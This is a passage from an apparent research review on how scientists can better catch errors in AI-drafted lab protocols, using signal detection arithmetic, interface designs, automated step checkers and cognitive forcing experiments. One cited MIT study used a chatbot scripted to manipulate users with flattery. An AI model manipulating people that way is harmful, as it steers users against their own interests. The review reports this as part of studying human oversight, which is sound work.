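Slow feedback might therefore protect protocol reviewers slightly, though it also leaves them unaware of what they miss. The protection is probably weakest for routine work. A scientist who approves a draft PCR protocol in the morning often has a good result by the afternoon, and after 50 such days has received feedback similar to that in the experiments.

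Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They had 60 people search for a colored T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Those searching for rare targets missed more of them, as expected. But in most of the analyses, the models that best predicted accuracy relied on mind wandering, and adding the target's rarity improved them little or not at all.

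This looks more like a loss of sensitivity, because people whose minds had wandered made more mistakes on displays both with and without a target. Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering explains everything, because the evidence against a direct effect of rarity was weak in some analyses and that conclusion would contradict two decades of research. Asking people so often about their thoughts may also have kept them more attentive than usual.

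A single online experiment can't outweigh 29 publications, and both explanations can be true. A reviewer can lose focus during one draft and, in the next, notice that 68 °C seems high but decide not to object.

### A worked example with 200 protocols

Suppose an AI system drafts 200 protocols, and 4 of them contain a serious error. The reviewer has a *d′* of 2, meaning that their suspicion averages 0 for sound protocols and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group.

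A neutral threshold lies halfway between the averages, at 1. This is one standard deviation below the average for faulty protocols, so on a normal curve the reviewer catches 84% of them. The reviewer also objects to 16% of the sound ones. In this batch, the reviewer would on average catch 3.4 of the 4 errors and raise 31 false alarms among the 196 sound protocols, so only about one objection in ten would be justified.

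Few people would keep that up for long. A reviewer who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm equally, would object only when a protocol was more likely to be faulty than sound. Sound protocols outnumber faulty ones by 196 to 4, or 49 to 1, so the suspicion has to be high enough to outweigh those odds. With these two normal curves, a suspicion of *x* is *e*^(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from a faulty protocol as from a sound one. The threshold is the point at which this ratio equals 49:

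2*x* − 2 = ln 49

*x* = 1 + (ln 49) / 2 ≈ 2.95

That is almost one standard deviation above the average for *faulty* protocols. The reviewer now catches only 17% of them, or 0.7 out of 4, and raises 0.3 false alarms. Total mistakes fall from about 32 to 3.6, so the reviewer judges 98% of protocols correctly.

A reviewer who approved all 200 protocols without opening them would make 4 mistakes and be right 98% of the time. When errors are this rare, overall accuracy is an almost useless measure of a reviewer.

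The strict threshold is the best one only if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, which is seldom true in a laboratory. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, argue for combining the uncertainty of the evidence with the costs and benefits of each outcome. In this example, let *C* be the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then

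*x* = 1 + ln(49 / *C*) / 2

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms (*C*) | Best threshold | Faulty protocols caught, out of 4 | Sound protocols questioned, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 0.7 (17%) | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 2.3 (58%) | 7 |
| 49 | 1.00 | 3.4 (84%) | 31 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 3.7 (91%) | 51 |

The neutral threshold is the best choice when one miss does as much harm as 49 false alarms. With that weighting, the reviewer's mistakes over the whole batch do as much harm as about 62 false alarms under the neutral threshold. Under the strict threshold, they do as much harm as about 163, even though the reviewer makes far fewer of them.

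Suppose a false alarm takes 15 minutes, because the reviewer has to look something up and perhaps ask a colleague. A failed PCR that wastes a four-hour afternoon uses as much time as 16 false alarms, and the best threshold would catch about two-thirds of such errors. A contaminated cell line that takes a 40-hour week to replace uses as much time as 160 false alarms, which justifies questioning many sound protocols. The reviewer should therefore question the cell-culture protocol much more readily than the PCR protocol.

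In practice, reviewers probably feel the consequences of a false alarm more than those of a miss, even though a miss wastes more time. A false alarm takes 15 minutes of their own time and may embarrass them that same day. After a miss, someone else loses a week the next month, and people may blame bad luck. A reviewer who adjusts to the consequences they notice will drift toward the top row of the table.

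Better AI drafts would also reduce the share of faulty protocols that reviewers catch. If 0.4% of protocols were faulty, roughly the rate of known flaws in Ginkgo's plate designs, a reviewer who still tried to minimize total mistakes would catch only about 4% of the faulty ones. Fewer faulty protocols would reach the bench, but the review would contribute almost nothing.

The *d′* of 2 is an assumption, since nobody has measured sensitivity in protocol review, and no single value would fit every kind of error. A student who doesn't know that a PCR needs a no-template control won't be suspicious when the draft omits one. The student's *d′* for that error is close to zero, and lowering the threshold would only make the student object to more sound protocols.

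A more sensitive reviewer can catch more faulty protocols without the extra false alarms that always come from lowering the threshold. If the reviewer's *d′* rose from 2 to 3, then using the threshold that minimizes total mistakes in the original batch, they would catch 58% of the faulty protocols instead of 17%, still with fewer than one false alarm on average. With a *d′* of 2, they would have to question seven sound protocols to catch 58%.

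## Which interface designs help reviewers find errors?

An interface can help by raising reviewers' sensitivity to errors (*d′*) or by lowering their threshold for objecting. Some well-meant designs raise that threshold instead.

Most tests of these designs took place in control rooms, operating rooms and offices. Researchers have tested automatic checkers on protocols, but they measured which errors the software found, and a person using it may find different ones.

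### Showing what the AI did and why

Human-factors researchers call automation transparent if its operator can see what it is doing and why. In a protocol, this could mean a short note beside each value, such as "68 °C, 5 °C below the primers' melting temperature of 73 °C". A reviewer may hesitate to challenge a bare "68 °C", but the note gives them something to check. A reviewer who finds that the primers melt at 60 °C can tell that 68 °C is too high.

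The most realistic tests of transparency gave mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the workings of automation attached to individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. The benefit disappeared in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays.

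An AI that writes protocols is more like the procedure automation than the valve controller. Procedures may be harder to explain because they involve a chain of decisions, whereas an operator can see at a glance that an interlock is holding a valve shut. But the third experiment also used a different kind of display, so the display may be at fault.

The evidence on transparent automation is also inconclusive. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of the leading framework, which came from US military research and has three levels of information: what the automation is trying to do, how it reasons, and what it expects to happen. More transparency improved performance as predicted in only some tests, and gains in situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also put different information at the same level, which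 made it hard to tell what each experiment had tested. But hiding the automation can also be dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which involved an automatic flight-control function that its developers had deliberately hidden from pilots.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) shows more clearly how transparency can fail. In this laboratory experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A software adviser recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, bar charts showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. If the adviser had left out the rain, the chart had no rain symbol, and if it had miscalculated the rain's effect, the chart showed the wrong number. Students could find every error by comparing the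 chart with the map.

With the charts, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and trusted the adviser more, but they were no more likely to reject wrong advice. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (*d′*) rose, but so did their bias toward agreeing.

This is the less useful half of the benefit for protocol review, because reviewers already approve nearly all the sound drafts they see and have little to gain from accepting good advice more readily. An AI model can also write a convincing reason for a wrong value. Explanations are probably safest when they give the reviewer things to check, such as the primer sequences and the calculation, but the students also had checkable information and did not use it enough.

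An easier option is to explain the system before people use it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants in a ship-navigation task which features an imperfect decision aid used. These participants followed the aid's advice more and performed better. A laboratory could tell reviewers that its drafting system uses the primer sequences but has no data on what is in the freezer. This would at least suggest where to look for errors, although the improvement in the experiment came from following the aid, which doesn't help when the aid is wrong.

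### Making relations visible

The master mix error in the PCR draft is hard to see because the recipe table and the sample list each look fine separately. Displaying the two quantities together would spare the reviewer from remembering one while looking for the other.

Control-room designers have tried "ecological" displays. A conventional display is a diagram of pipes and valves with readings beside them. An ecological display also shows the physical relations that should hold between readings, for instance that the water entering a vessel should equal the water leaving it plus the water collecting inside. A mismatch indicates a fault, even one that nobody anticipated.

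*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested ecological displays with six licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator. The crews also used a computerized version of the plant's original panels and an improved version with small trend graphs. Three of the six scenarios involved problems that the plant's procedures covered, and the other three involved unfamiliar problems outside those procedures. An expert watched the turbine operators and gave them points for actions on a list prepared in advance.

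The ecological displays had a marked advantage when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm in an unfamiliar scenario. Differences elsewhere were negligible. This combined effect of display, scenario and phase explained 12% of the variation in scores after adjustment for workload (*p* = .02). Lau and colleagues had expected the displays to also help operators deal with unfamiliar problems after the alarm, but the displays did not.

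The result comes from only six crews, so it needs repeating. It is still encouraging for protocol review, because reviewers also have to notice unexpected problems before anything has visibly gone wrong.

LabCompiler already produces most of what an ecological display of a protocol would need. Li and colleagues use it to convert the protocol's text into a graph in which each node is an operation with its materials, quantities and conditions, and links show which operations depend on others. A second version breaks compound instructions into single actions. For example, an instruction to add 100 µL of dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers.

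In the PCR draft, "add 20 µL of master mix to each tube" would become 24 transfers from a container holding 400 µL:

400 − (24 × 20) = −80 µL

A display could draw the container as a bar that shrinks with each transfer. The bar would be empty after the twentieth tube, with four tubes still to fill. The reviewer could see the shortage without comparing two pages or already suspecting a problem.

The other two faults would be no easier to see. The annealing temperature would still be a plausible number, and the missing control would have no node because the draft never mentions it. A laboratory could add an empty slot for each control that a PCR requires, but someone would first have to decide which controls to include. Missing quantities could be easier to notice because LabCompiler leaves out an unknown value instead of filling in a default. A display could then show "add buffer" with a blank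 space for the volume.

The graph may also misrepresent the protocol. When Li and colleagues had AI models judge its fidelity, it scored 96.4 out of 100 for covering the operations, 96.2 for preserving details and 94.6 for preserving relations between operations. The lowest score was for relations, which are the main reason for drawing a graph. If the software misread the sample list as 20 tubes, the volumes would balance. But each node includes the sentence it came from, so a suspicious reviewer can check. Li and colleagues did not test whether people find more errors with the graph, so any such benefit is a prediction.

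### Pictures that work at a glance

Visual Patient, a monitor that anesthesia researchers developed in Zurich, shows a patient's readings as an animated figure instead of numbers. The figure's skin turns purple if blood oxygen is low, and the figure appears to give off heat if the patient's temperature is too high.

Tscholl and colleagues describe the first comparison, in which 32 anesthetists watched short recordings and then recalled the state of 11 vital signs. After three seconds, they recalled more than twice as many with the figure as with a conventional monitor. Garot, Rössler and colleagues (2020), in *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, made the task harder by showing six patients at once, two of them critically ill. The 38 doctors and nurses had to recall 22 vital signs, 11 for each critical patient.

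| Viewing time | Median recalled, conventional monitor | Median recalled, with avatar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7 | 11 | Significant (*p* < .001) |
| 30 seconds | 15 | 16 | Not significant (*p* = .055) |

Showing vital signs as an avatar seems to help people take in more at once. In an eye-tracking study, *The Mechanisms Responsible for Improved Information Transfer in Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring*, anesthesiologists looked at more vital signs in the same time when they used the avatar. But when people had half a minute to look, they did nearly as well with numbers.

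The benefit is also less obvious in realistic work. Ljubenovic, Said and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, tracked team leaders' eyes during ten-minute emergencies. Leaders looked at the monitor about 5% of the time, and the avatar made no significant difference to this. When a split screen showed both displays, they looked at the numbers for a median of 24.3 seconds and at the avatar for 6.8. They may have glanced at the avatar to see what was wrong and then checked the numbers, or they may have preferred the display they knew. The researchers note that the avatar helped teams diagnose the problem more quickly in these simulations.

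Showing a protocol's values as pictures is unlikely to help a reviewer much if they spend ten minutes on it, but it might help more if they skim it between two cell-culture passages. Protocol values are harder to show this way than patients' vital signs. Every patient has the same vital signs, with fairly well-known healthy ranges, whereas 4 °C is right for one incubation and would ruin another. Pictures therefore suit volumes that must add up better than temperatures whose correct value depends on the experiment.

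Pictures could also summarize many drafts at once. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) displays the criticisms that an automated reviewer made of 103 AI-written research papers. It shows which weaknesses recur, which occur together and which are most common in low-scoring papers. A similar display of a month's protocol drafts might show that the AI keeps omitting controls, and reviewers would then know to check for missing controls. Pal and Mueller demonstrate the display with a case study. The display omits any weakness that the automated reviewer misses.

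### Showing changes against a trusted protocol

Scientists often ask an AI to adapt a protocol that already works. Ordinary software can then compare the two versions and mark everything the AI added, deleted or altered. The reviewer judges perhaps a dozen changes instead of reading four pages. Deleted steps appear with a line through them, so the reviewer does not have to notice that they are missing.

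Suppose the trusted PCR protocol is for 20 samples, anneals at 55 °C and includes a no-template control. The AI adapts it for 24 samples and produces the faulty draft. The comparison marks the new number of samples, the change from 55 °C to 68 °C and the deleted control. It marks nothing in the recipe table, which the AI should have scaled up for 24 samples but left unchanged. A reviewer who reads only the marked changes will find the wrong temperature and the missing control, but will probably miss the error in the table.

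This kind of error may be common, since even the best model on Benchling's adaptation tasks often missed some of what a change affected. For each marked change, a reviewer therefore needs to ask what else should have changed. The volume graph would show the master mix error, so the two displays would work well together.

Reviewers should see the differences between the original protocol and the AI's version marked by a conventional text-comparison program rather than a language model. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a benchmark called AbsenceBench, in which models were given the original and edited versions of a document and had to identify what was missing. They did badly, though a simple text-comparison program does this task exactly. But if the AI rewords every sentence, such a program marks the whole page, and the important changes are hard to find among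 the trivial ones. The AI therefore needs instructions to leave wording alone unless the experiment requires a change.

LabCompiler's repair agent follows a rule like this and logs each repair with the evidence for it. An entry for the master mix might list the 400 µL in the table, the 24 tubes at 20 µL each, and the new total of 480 µL, which the reviewer can check in seconds.

The trace covers only what the system noticed, and some of its repairs are wrong. The version with the most worked examples to consult averaged a repair score of 54 out of 100 across the planted errors. Li and colleagues call a protocol "verified" once it passes the system's checks, but they explain that passing does not prove it scientifically correct. A busy reviewer who sees only the word "verified" could easily assume the protocol is correct. A plainer label, such as "checked by software: 3 repairs", would be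 safer. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether the trace helps reviewers catch errors.

### Flagging suspicious steps

An automatic checker can also mark individual steps that it classifies as wrong. *BioPRM*, published in October 2026, is the most thoroughly measured example for protocols. It is a language model that processes the scientist's request and the whole protocol, and its 8 billion parameters make it small by current standards. It gives each step an error score from 0 to 1 and flags any step that scores at least 0.76. It also identifies whether the problem is the action, the material, a parameter such as temperature, or a prerequisite that earlier steps have not met.

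The test set had 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps, of which 1,342 were wrong. The checker flagged 70.3% of the wrong steps and 1.6% of the correct ones. Suppose a laboratory runs it on drafts with 1,000 steps in total, 50 of them wrong. On average, the results would be:

| | Wrong steps (50) | Correct steps (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 935 |

Seven in ten flags are correct, which is good enough for reviewers to take them seriously. The larger general-purpose models in the comparison did worse with a standard prompt. GPT-6-luna, for example, found 56.6% of the wrong steps and flagged 8.4% of the correct ones. On the same 1,000 steps, it would catch 28 errors and wrongly flag about 80 correct steps.

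How much the flags help depends on what the reviewer does with the 950 unflagged steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer finds 60% of errors without flags and recognizes 90% of the errors that a flag points to.

| How the reviewer works | Steps read | Errors found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, without flags | 1,000 | 30 |
| Reads only the flagged steps | 50 | 32 |
| Reads everything, but skims unflagged steps and finds 20% of their errors | 1,000 | 35 |
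| Reads everything with the usual care, and uses the flags | 1,000 | 41 |

By reading only the flagged steps, this reviewer would find slightly more errors than by reading everything unaided, with a twentieth of the work, which makes the shortcut very tempting. But a reviewer who could find 80% of the errors alone would find 32 instead of 40. Reading only the flagged steps is better than reading everything unaided for reviewers who would find less than about 63% (0.703 × 0.9) of the errors alone, and worse for those who would find more.

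The checker also makes the remaining errors harder to find. One step in 20 is wrong overall, but only about one in 64 of the unflagged steps is. Reviewers who keep reading the unflagged steps will seldom find an error, and research on rare targets suggests that they will become more reluctant to object.

Better drafts would make the flags less useful. With only 5 wrong steps in 1,000, the checker would catch 3 or 4 of them and still raise 16 false flags. Fewer than one flag in five would be right, and reviewers might start dismissing them. Raising the threshold would reduce false flags but miss more errors. It makes more sense to set the threshold by how long a failure would delay the work, lower for a cell line that takes weeks to replace than for a quick PCR.

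The checker does particularly poorly on unmet prerequisites, such as washing labeled cells before quenching the reaction. It flagged and correctly classified only 49% of these errors. It would be even less likely to catch the missing no-template control, because there is no step to flag.

These figures could overstate how well the checker would work in everyday use. The researchers created most of the errors by altering reference protocols with a language model's help, and no protocol had more than seven steps. Real protocols are often longer, with more room for inconsistencies between distant steps. The figures also measure only the checker's performance, and *BioPRM* includes no experiment in which reviewers used the checker's flags.

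The checker also gives an overall verdict on each protocol. It identified 79.6% of the faulty protocols and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the sound ones. These rates give a *d′* of about 2.1, close to the value assumed for the reviewer of 200 protocols. If the checker's mistakes differ from the reviewer's, the two together should do better than either alone.

### Would more checkers find the rest?

Different checkers seem to miss different errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from using different systems.

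All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one, Litvak had removed the statements that the authors had registered their study in advance and reported all their measures. The paper still made sense without these statements, just as a PCR protocol makes sense without its no-template control. By contrast, AI models correctly classified most of the deleted steps in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where a later step always depended on the missing one.

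The papers were about psychology, and Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how well current protocol checkers perform. The difficulty with deletions is probably more general. A fixed list of required controls would guard against a missing control better than a fourth or fifth AI reader would.

Combining checkers also gives reviewers more to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 of the planted errors. All the systems together made about 3,600 comments, or some 360 per paper, including duplicates. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have been correct, since the original papers also had flaws, but Litvak did not measure how many were false. GPT-5.5 cost about four cents for each planted error it caught, so most of the expense would be paying a scientist to read the comments.

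### Highlighting doubtful text

The best evidence that marking AI-written text can help people comes from office work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Business researchers at the firm used ChatGPT output to write two company summaries and could consult any source. One group received plain text. A second group saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of things in the prompt that the output had left out. A third group saw these marks as well as statements that were probably correct, in purple.

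| What participants saw | Share of omissions detected | Extra time, compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | – |
| Errors and omissions marked | 54% | Not significant |
| Errors, omissions and probably correct text marked | 48% | 43% on the first task, 61% on the second |

People who saw plain text missed 31% more errors on the first task and 10% more on the second than people who saw marked text. Marking the probably correct text took a lot of time and had no apparent benefit. A protocol display should therefore leave probably correct text unmarked, which also avoids suggesting that someone has approved it.

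The rise in detected omissions is impressive, because omissions are hard to find in other ways. But the blue list depended on the prompt. A list like this would show that the draft lacked a no-template control if the scientist's request had specified one, but not if the request had just asked for "a PCR protocol for 24 samples". A laboratory can get more from this design by including its standard controls in every request.

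The marks were also better than most software could provide, since people had helped prepare them. A real tool would miss some errors and mark some correct text. The participants seem to have relied heavily on the AI anyway, because their final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to its output. Those who saw the marks did not feel any more aware of what errors to look for, so the benefit might disappear without the marks.

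Another approach is to have the AI mark the parts it is unsure of. The study in which students chose between uncrewed vehicles tested a version of this. For about half of the students, the adviser labeled each recommendation "highly confident" (90%) or "somewhat confident" (60%). The labels brought no overall improvement. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students rejected more wrong advice when the label was "somewhat confident", but they also rejected more correct advice. When the label was "highly confident", they rejected less of both. The labels changed how readily students accepted advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside a decision aid's recommendations.

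An older experiment with pilots had a better result, perhaps because its confidence labels were more informative. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots advice about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who also saw how confident the system was were less likely to follow wrong advice. The low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting it. The students' low-confidence advice was right more often than wrong, so a student with no opinion of their own did best to accept it.

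A mark of uncertainty on an AI-written protocol is usually weak evidence of an error. Even an annealing temperature that the AI is unsure about is more likely to be right than wrong, so the mark is useful only if it prompts the reviewer to check the temperature against the primers. Confident errors are a bigger problem. If the AI confidently gives a wrong temperature of 68 °C, the absence of a mark may make the reviewer less likely to question it.

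The MIT and Accenture team deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article gives no separate detection rate for them. It is therefore unclear whether the highlights made people more careful throughout or drew their attention away from the unmarked text. Until someone measures this with protocols, the cautious choice is to let reviewers read the draft and note their objections before any flags or highlights appear.

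## Does making reviewers think before they approve reduce missed errors?

A laboratory can hide a checker's flags until the reviewer has noted their own objections. Psychologists call a rule or interface like this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt experts before they act on a first impression.

Forcing people to think reduced how often they accepted wrong AI advice in some experiments, but several recent trials found little or no benefit. None of these trials used laboratory protocols, and most participants were members of the public recruited online.

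### Six techniques and the misses they address

Each main technique addresses one or two of the three causes of missed errors: not looking, misplaced trust and lack of knowledge.

| Technique | Example from the PCR draft | Cause of a miss that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | The reviewer writes "55 °C" before opening the draft | Misplaced trust |
| Imposed delay | The approve button stays inactive for two minutes | Not looking, if the reviewer uses the time to read |
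| Recalculating key quantities | The reviewer works out the master mix for 24 tubes | Not looking, and some misplaced trust |
| Predicting the result of a step | The reviewer states how much mix will remain after the last tube | Not looking, and some misplaced trust |
| Written reasons for approval | The reviewer explains why 68 °C suits these primers | Misplaced trust |
| Item-by-item checklist | "Which tube is the no-template control?" | Not looking, and some lack of knowledge |

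Only the checklist gives reviewers knowledge they may lack, such as the fact that a PCR needs a no-template control. Deciding first can still expose a gap in their knowledge. For example, a student who can't write down an annealing temperature finds out that they need to ask someone before approving the protocol.

Of the six methods, a delay is in theory the weakest, because the reviewer can spend it reading email. Recalculating takes more thought than charting, which did not make anesthetists measurably more attentive.

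### The first experiment with AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions. They analyzed answers from 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and named another ingredient.

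Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence estimate. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Another group had no AI.

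| When the AI was wrong | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people stop and think recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen the advice.

Forcing also seems to have made participants less accurate when the AI was right. Over all the meals, the two groups with AI advice picked the right ingredient about equally often, 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, those averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. Some participants apparently became more willing to reject advice in general, which is less useful to a scientist whose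 drafts are nearly all sound.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

Buçinca and colleagues found mixed evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most, although their study is often cited for showing this. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system again did not differ significantly. The clearer finding was that trusting and liking the system more correlated with doing worse when the AI was wrong. A laboratory that chooses the review software its reviewers prefer could therefore end up with a version that leads them to miss more errors.

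Forcing people to think helped some more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people with high and low scores both got better at finding the carbohydrate source. But only the high scorers improved significantly at the whole decision, which also included choosing the best replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for low scorers. Scientists probably enjoy effortful thinking more than most people, though perhaps not when reviewing many similar protocols.

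### Questions about a plan with several steps

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used material closer to a protocol. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's step-by-step plans for writing tasks, along with the drafts that followed from them. The five tasks included analyzing reviews of an app to find its usability problems. The researchers put a fault into three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps.

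One group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth clicked "Proceed".

People who named assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Answering both questions was no better than naming assumptions alone. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful.

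A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranks the groups by accuracy in exactly the opposite order, with the people who named assumptions at the bottom. It also reverses the results for the tasks, so that people seem to do better on faulty plans than on sound ones. The analysis probably swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, people who named assumptions did do better than those who were asked no question. As published, though, the two analyses contradict each other, so the trial is weak support for either question.

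Protocol reviewers still have a good reason to prefer the question about assumptions. If they ask what an annealing temperature of 68 °C assumes, the answer is that the primers melt at about 73 °C, which they can check against the data sheet. Asking what would happen if annealing failed only yields the answer "no product", which is true at any temperature and so doesn't show that 68 °C is wrong.

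### Having to write a reply

Many organizations require a written reason for a decision, hoping that people will think harder if they have to explain themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an MIT test of a similar requirement. 150 people made choices, such as booking a hotel, with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them through flattery and other tricks. Some participants only saw a warning when the manipulation happened, while others also had to write a response to it.

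Without a warning, people followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. The plain warning reduced this to 53.7%. With the compulsory reply, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers had predicted the version with the reply would work best. They suggest that composing an answer may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention.

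The experiment split 150 people into five groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested resistance to a manipulative chatbot, which is a different task from finding a wrong temperature. The result is still a reason for a laboratory to hesitate before adding a "reason for approval" box to every protocol. A reviewer who trusts the draft can easily write "standard conditions, looks fine". Journal reviewers also did not find more errors when they signed their reports.

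*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues as evidence that cognitive forcing can fail to counter biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. An earlier experiment on such emergencies, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, suggests that changing the form of the advice may work better. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between sending medical help and calling the police. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI.

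In a protocol, a descriptive flag might read "annealing temperature is 8 °C above the primers' melting temperature", while a recommendation would be "change to 55 °C" or "ready to approve". The descriptive version leaves the reviewer to decide what to do, and it takes none of their time.

### What happens when flagging an error means extra work

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the Harvard Data Science Review in April 2026), used a task much like checking a recipe table. Its 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each below a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves so that they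 could control the errors.

They varied three things at random:

- Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked one as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

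Participants who had to do the extra work of typing a correction marked fewer values as incorrect and accepted more wrong ones. The abstract of the published *Bias in the Loop* mentions only these missed errors, but the same participants also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, and an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics found no difference in accuracy.

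In signal detection terms, the extra typing raised people's threshold for objecting but left their ability to tell correct from incorrect roughly unchanged. Whether that does harm depends on the consequences of missing an error. Raising the threshold is a mistake when a missed error could ruin a cell culture that takes weeks to replace.

Many review systems probably push reviewers toward approval by accident. Approving a protocol takes one click, while rejecting it means explaining the problem, finding the right value, and perhaps waiting for a new draft. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the values and another correct the ones that were flagged. A laboratory could more simply let a reviewer flag a value such as "68 °C" with one click, then have the AI or a colleague find the primer data before anyone decides on a fix.

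The other two manipulations made no meaningful difference. People who saw three wrong values at the start were no more careful afterwards than people who saw three correct ones. The bonus did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and few people could win it, or because participants were already trying hard.

The types of error participants caught support the second explanation. They caught 82% of values with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, and extra effort would not have helped much with these.

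Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than any of the manipulations. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with a lower opinion of AI caught more wrong values, rejected more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. These results don't show that a laboratory should choose its most skeptical member as reviewer, because over half of the seven scored values were wrong, so suspicion was usually correct. If only two protocols in a hundred were faulty, the same suspicion would mostly produce false alarms.

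The participants were paid online workers with no stake in the figures, and the task covered only ten tables. Every participant also saw the AI's value, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done by finding the number themselves.

### Deciding first when the answer is four pages long

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is easy when that answer is a single choice, such as an ingredient. The person picks one and then compares it with the AI's. But a protocol may contain a hundred values and steps, and a reviewer who wrote their own version first would be doing the work the AI was supposed to save.

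Comparing the two versions would also be hard, because two scientists can write working PCR protocols that differ on half their lines. The reviewer would have to decide which differences matter, and would probably be tired by the time they reached an important one.

People may also combine their own answer with the AI's instead of choosing between them. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people worked on 272 short tasks. They had to answer customer-support questions accurately from a reference document, with help from a language model that sometimes invented facts. The researchers tried three forcing techniques, in which people wrote their own answer first, read the document first, or highlighted text.

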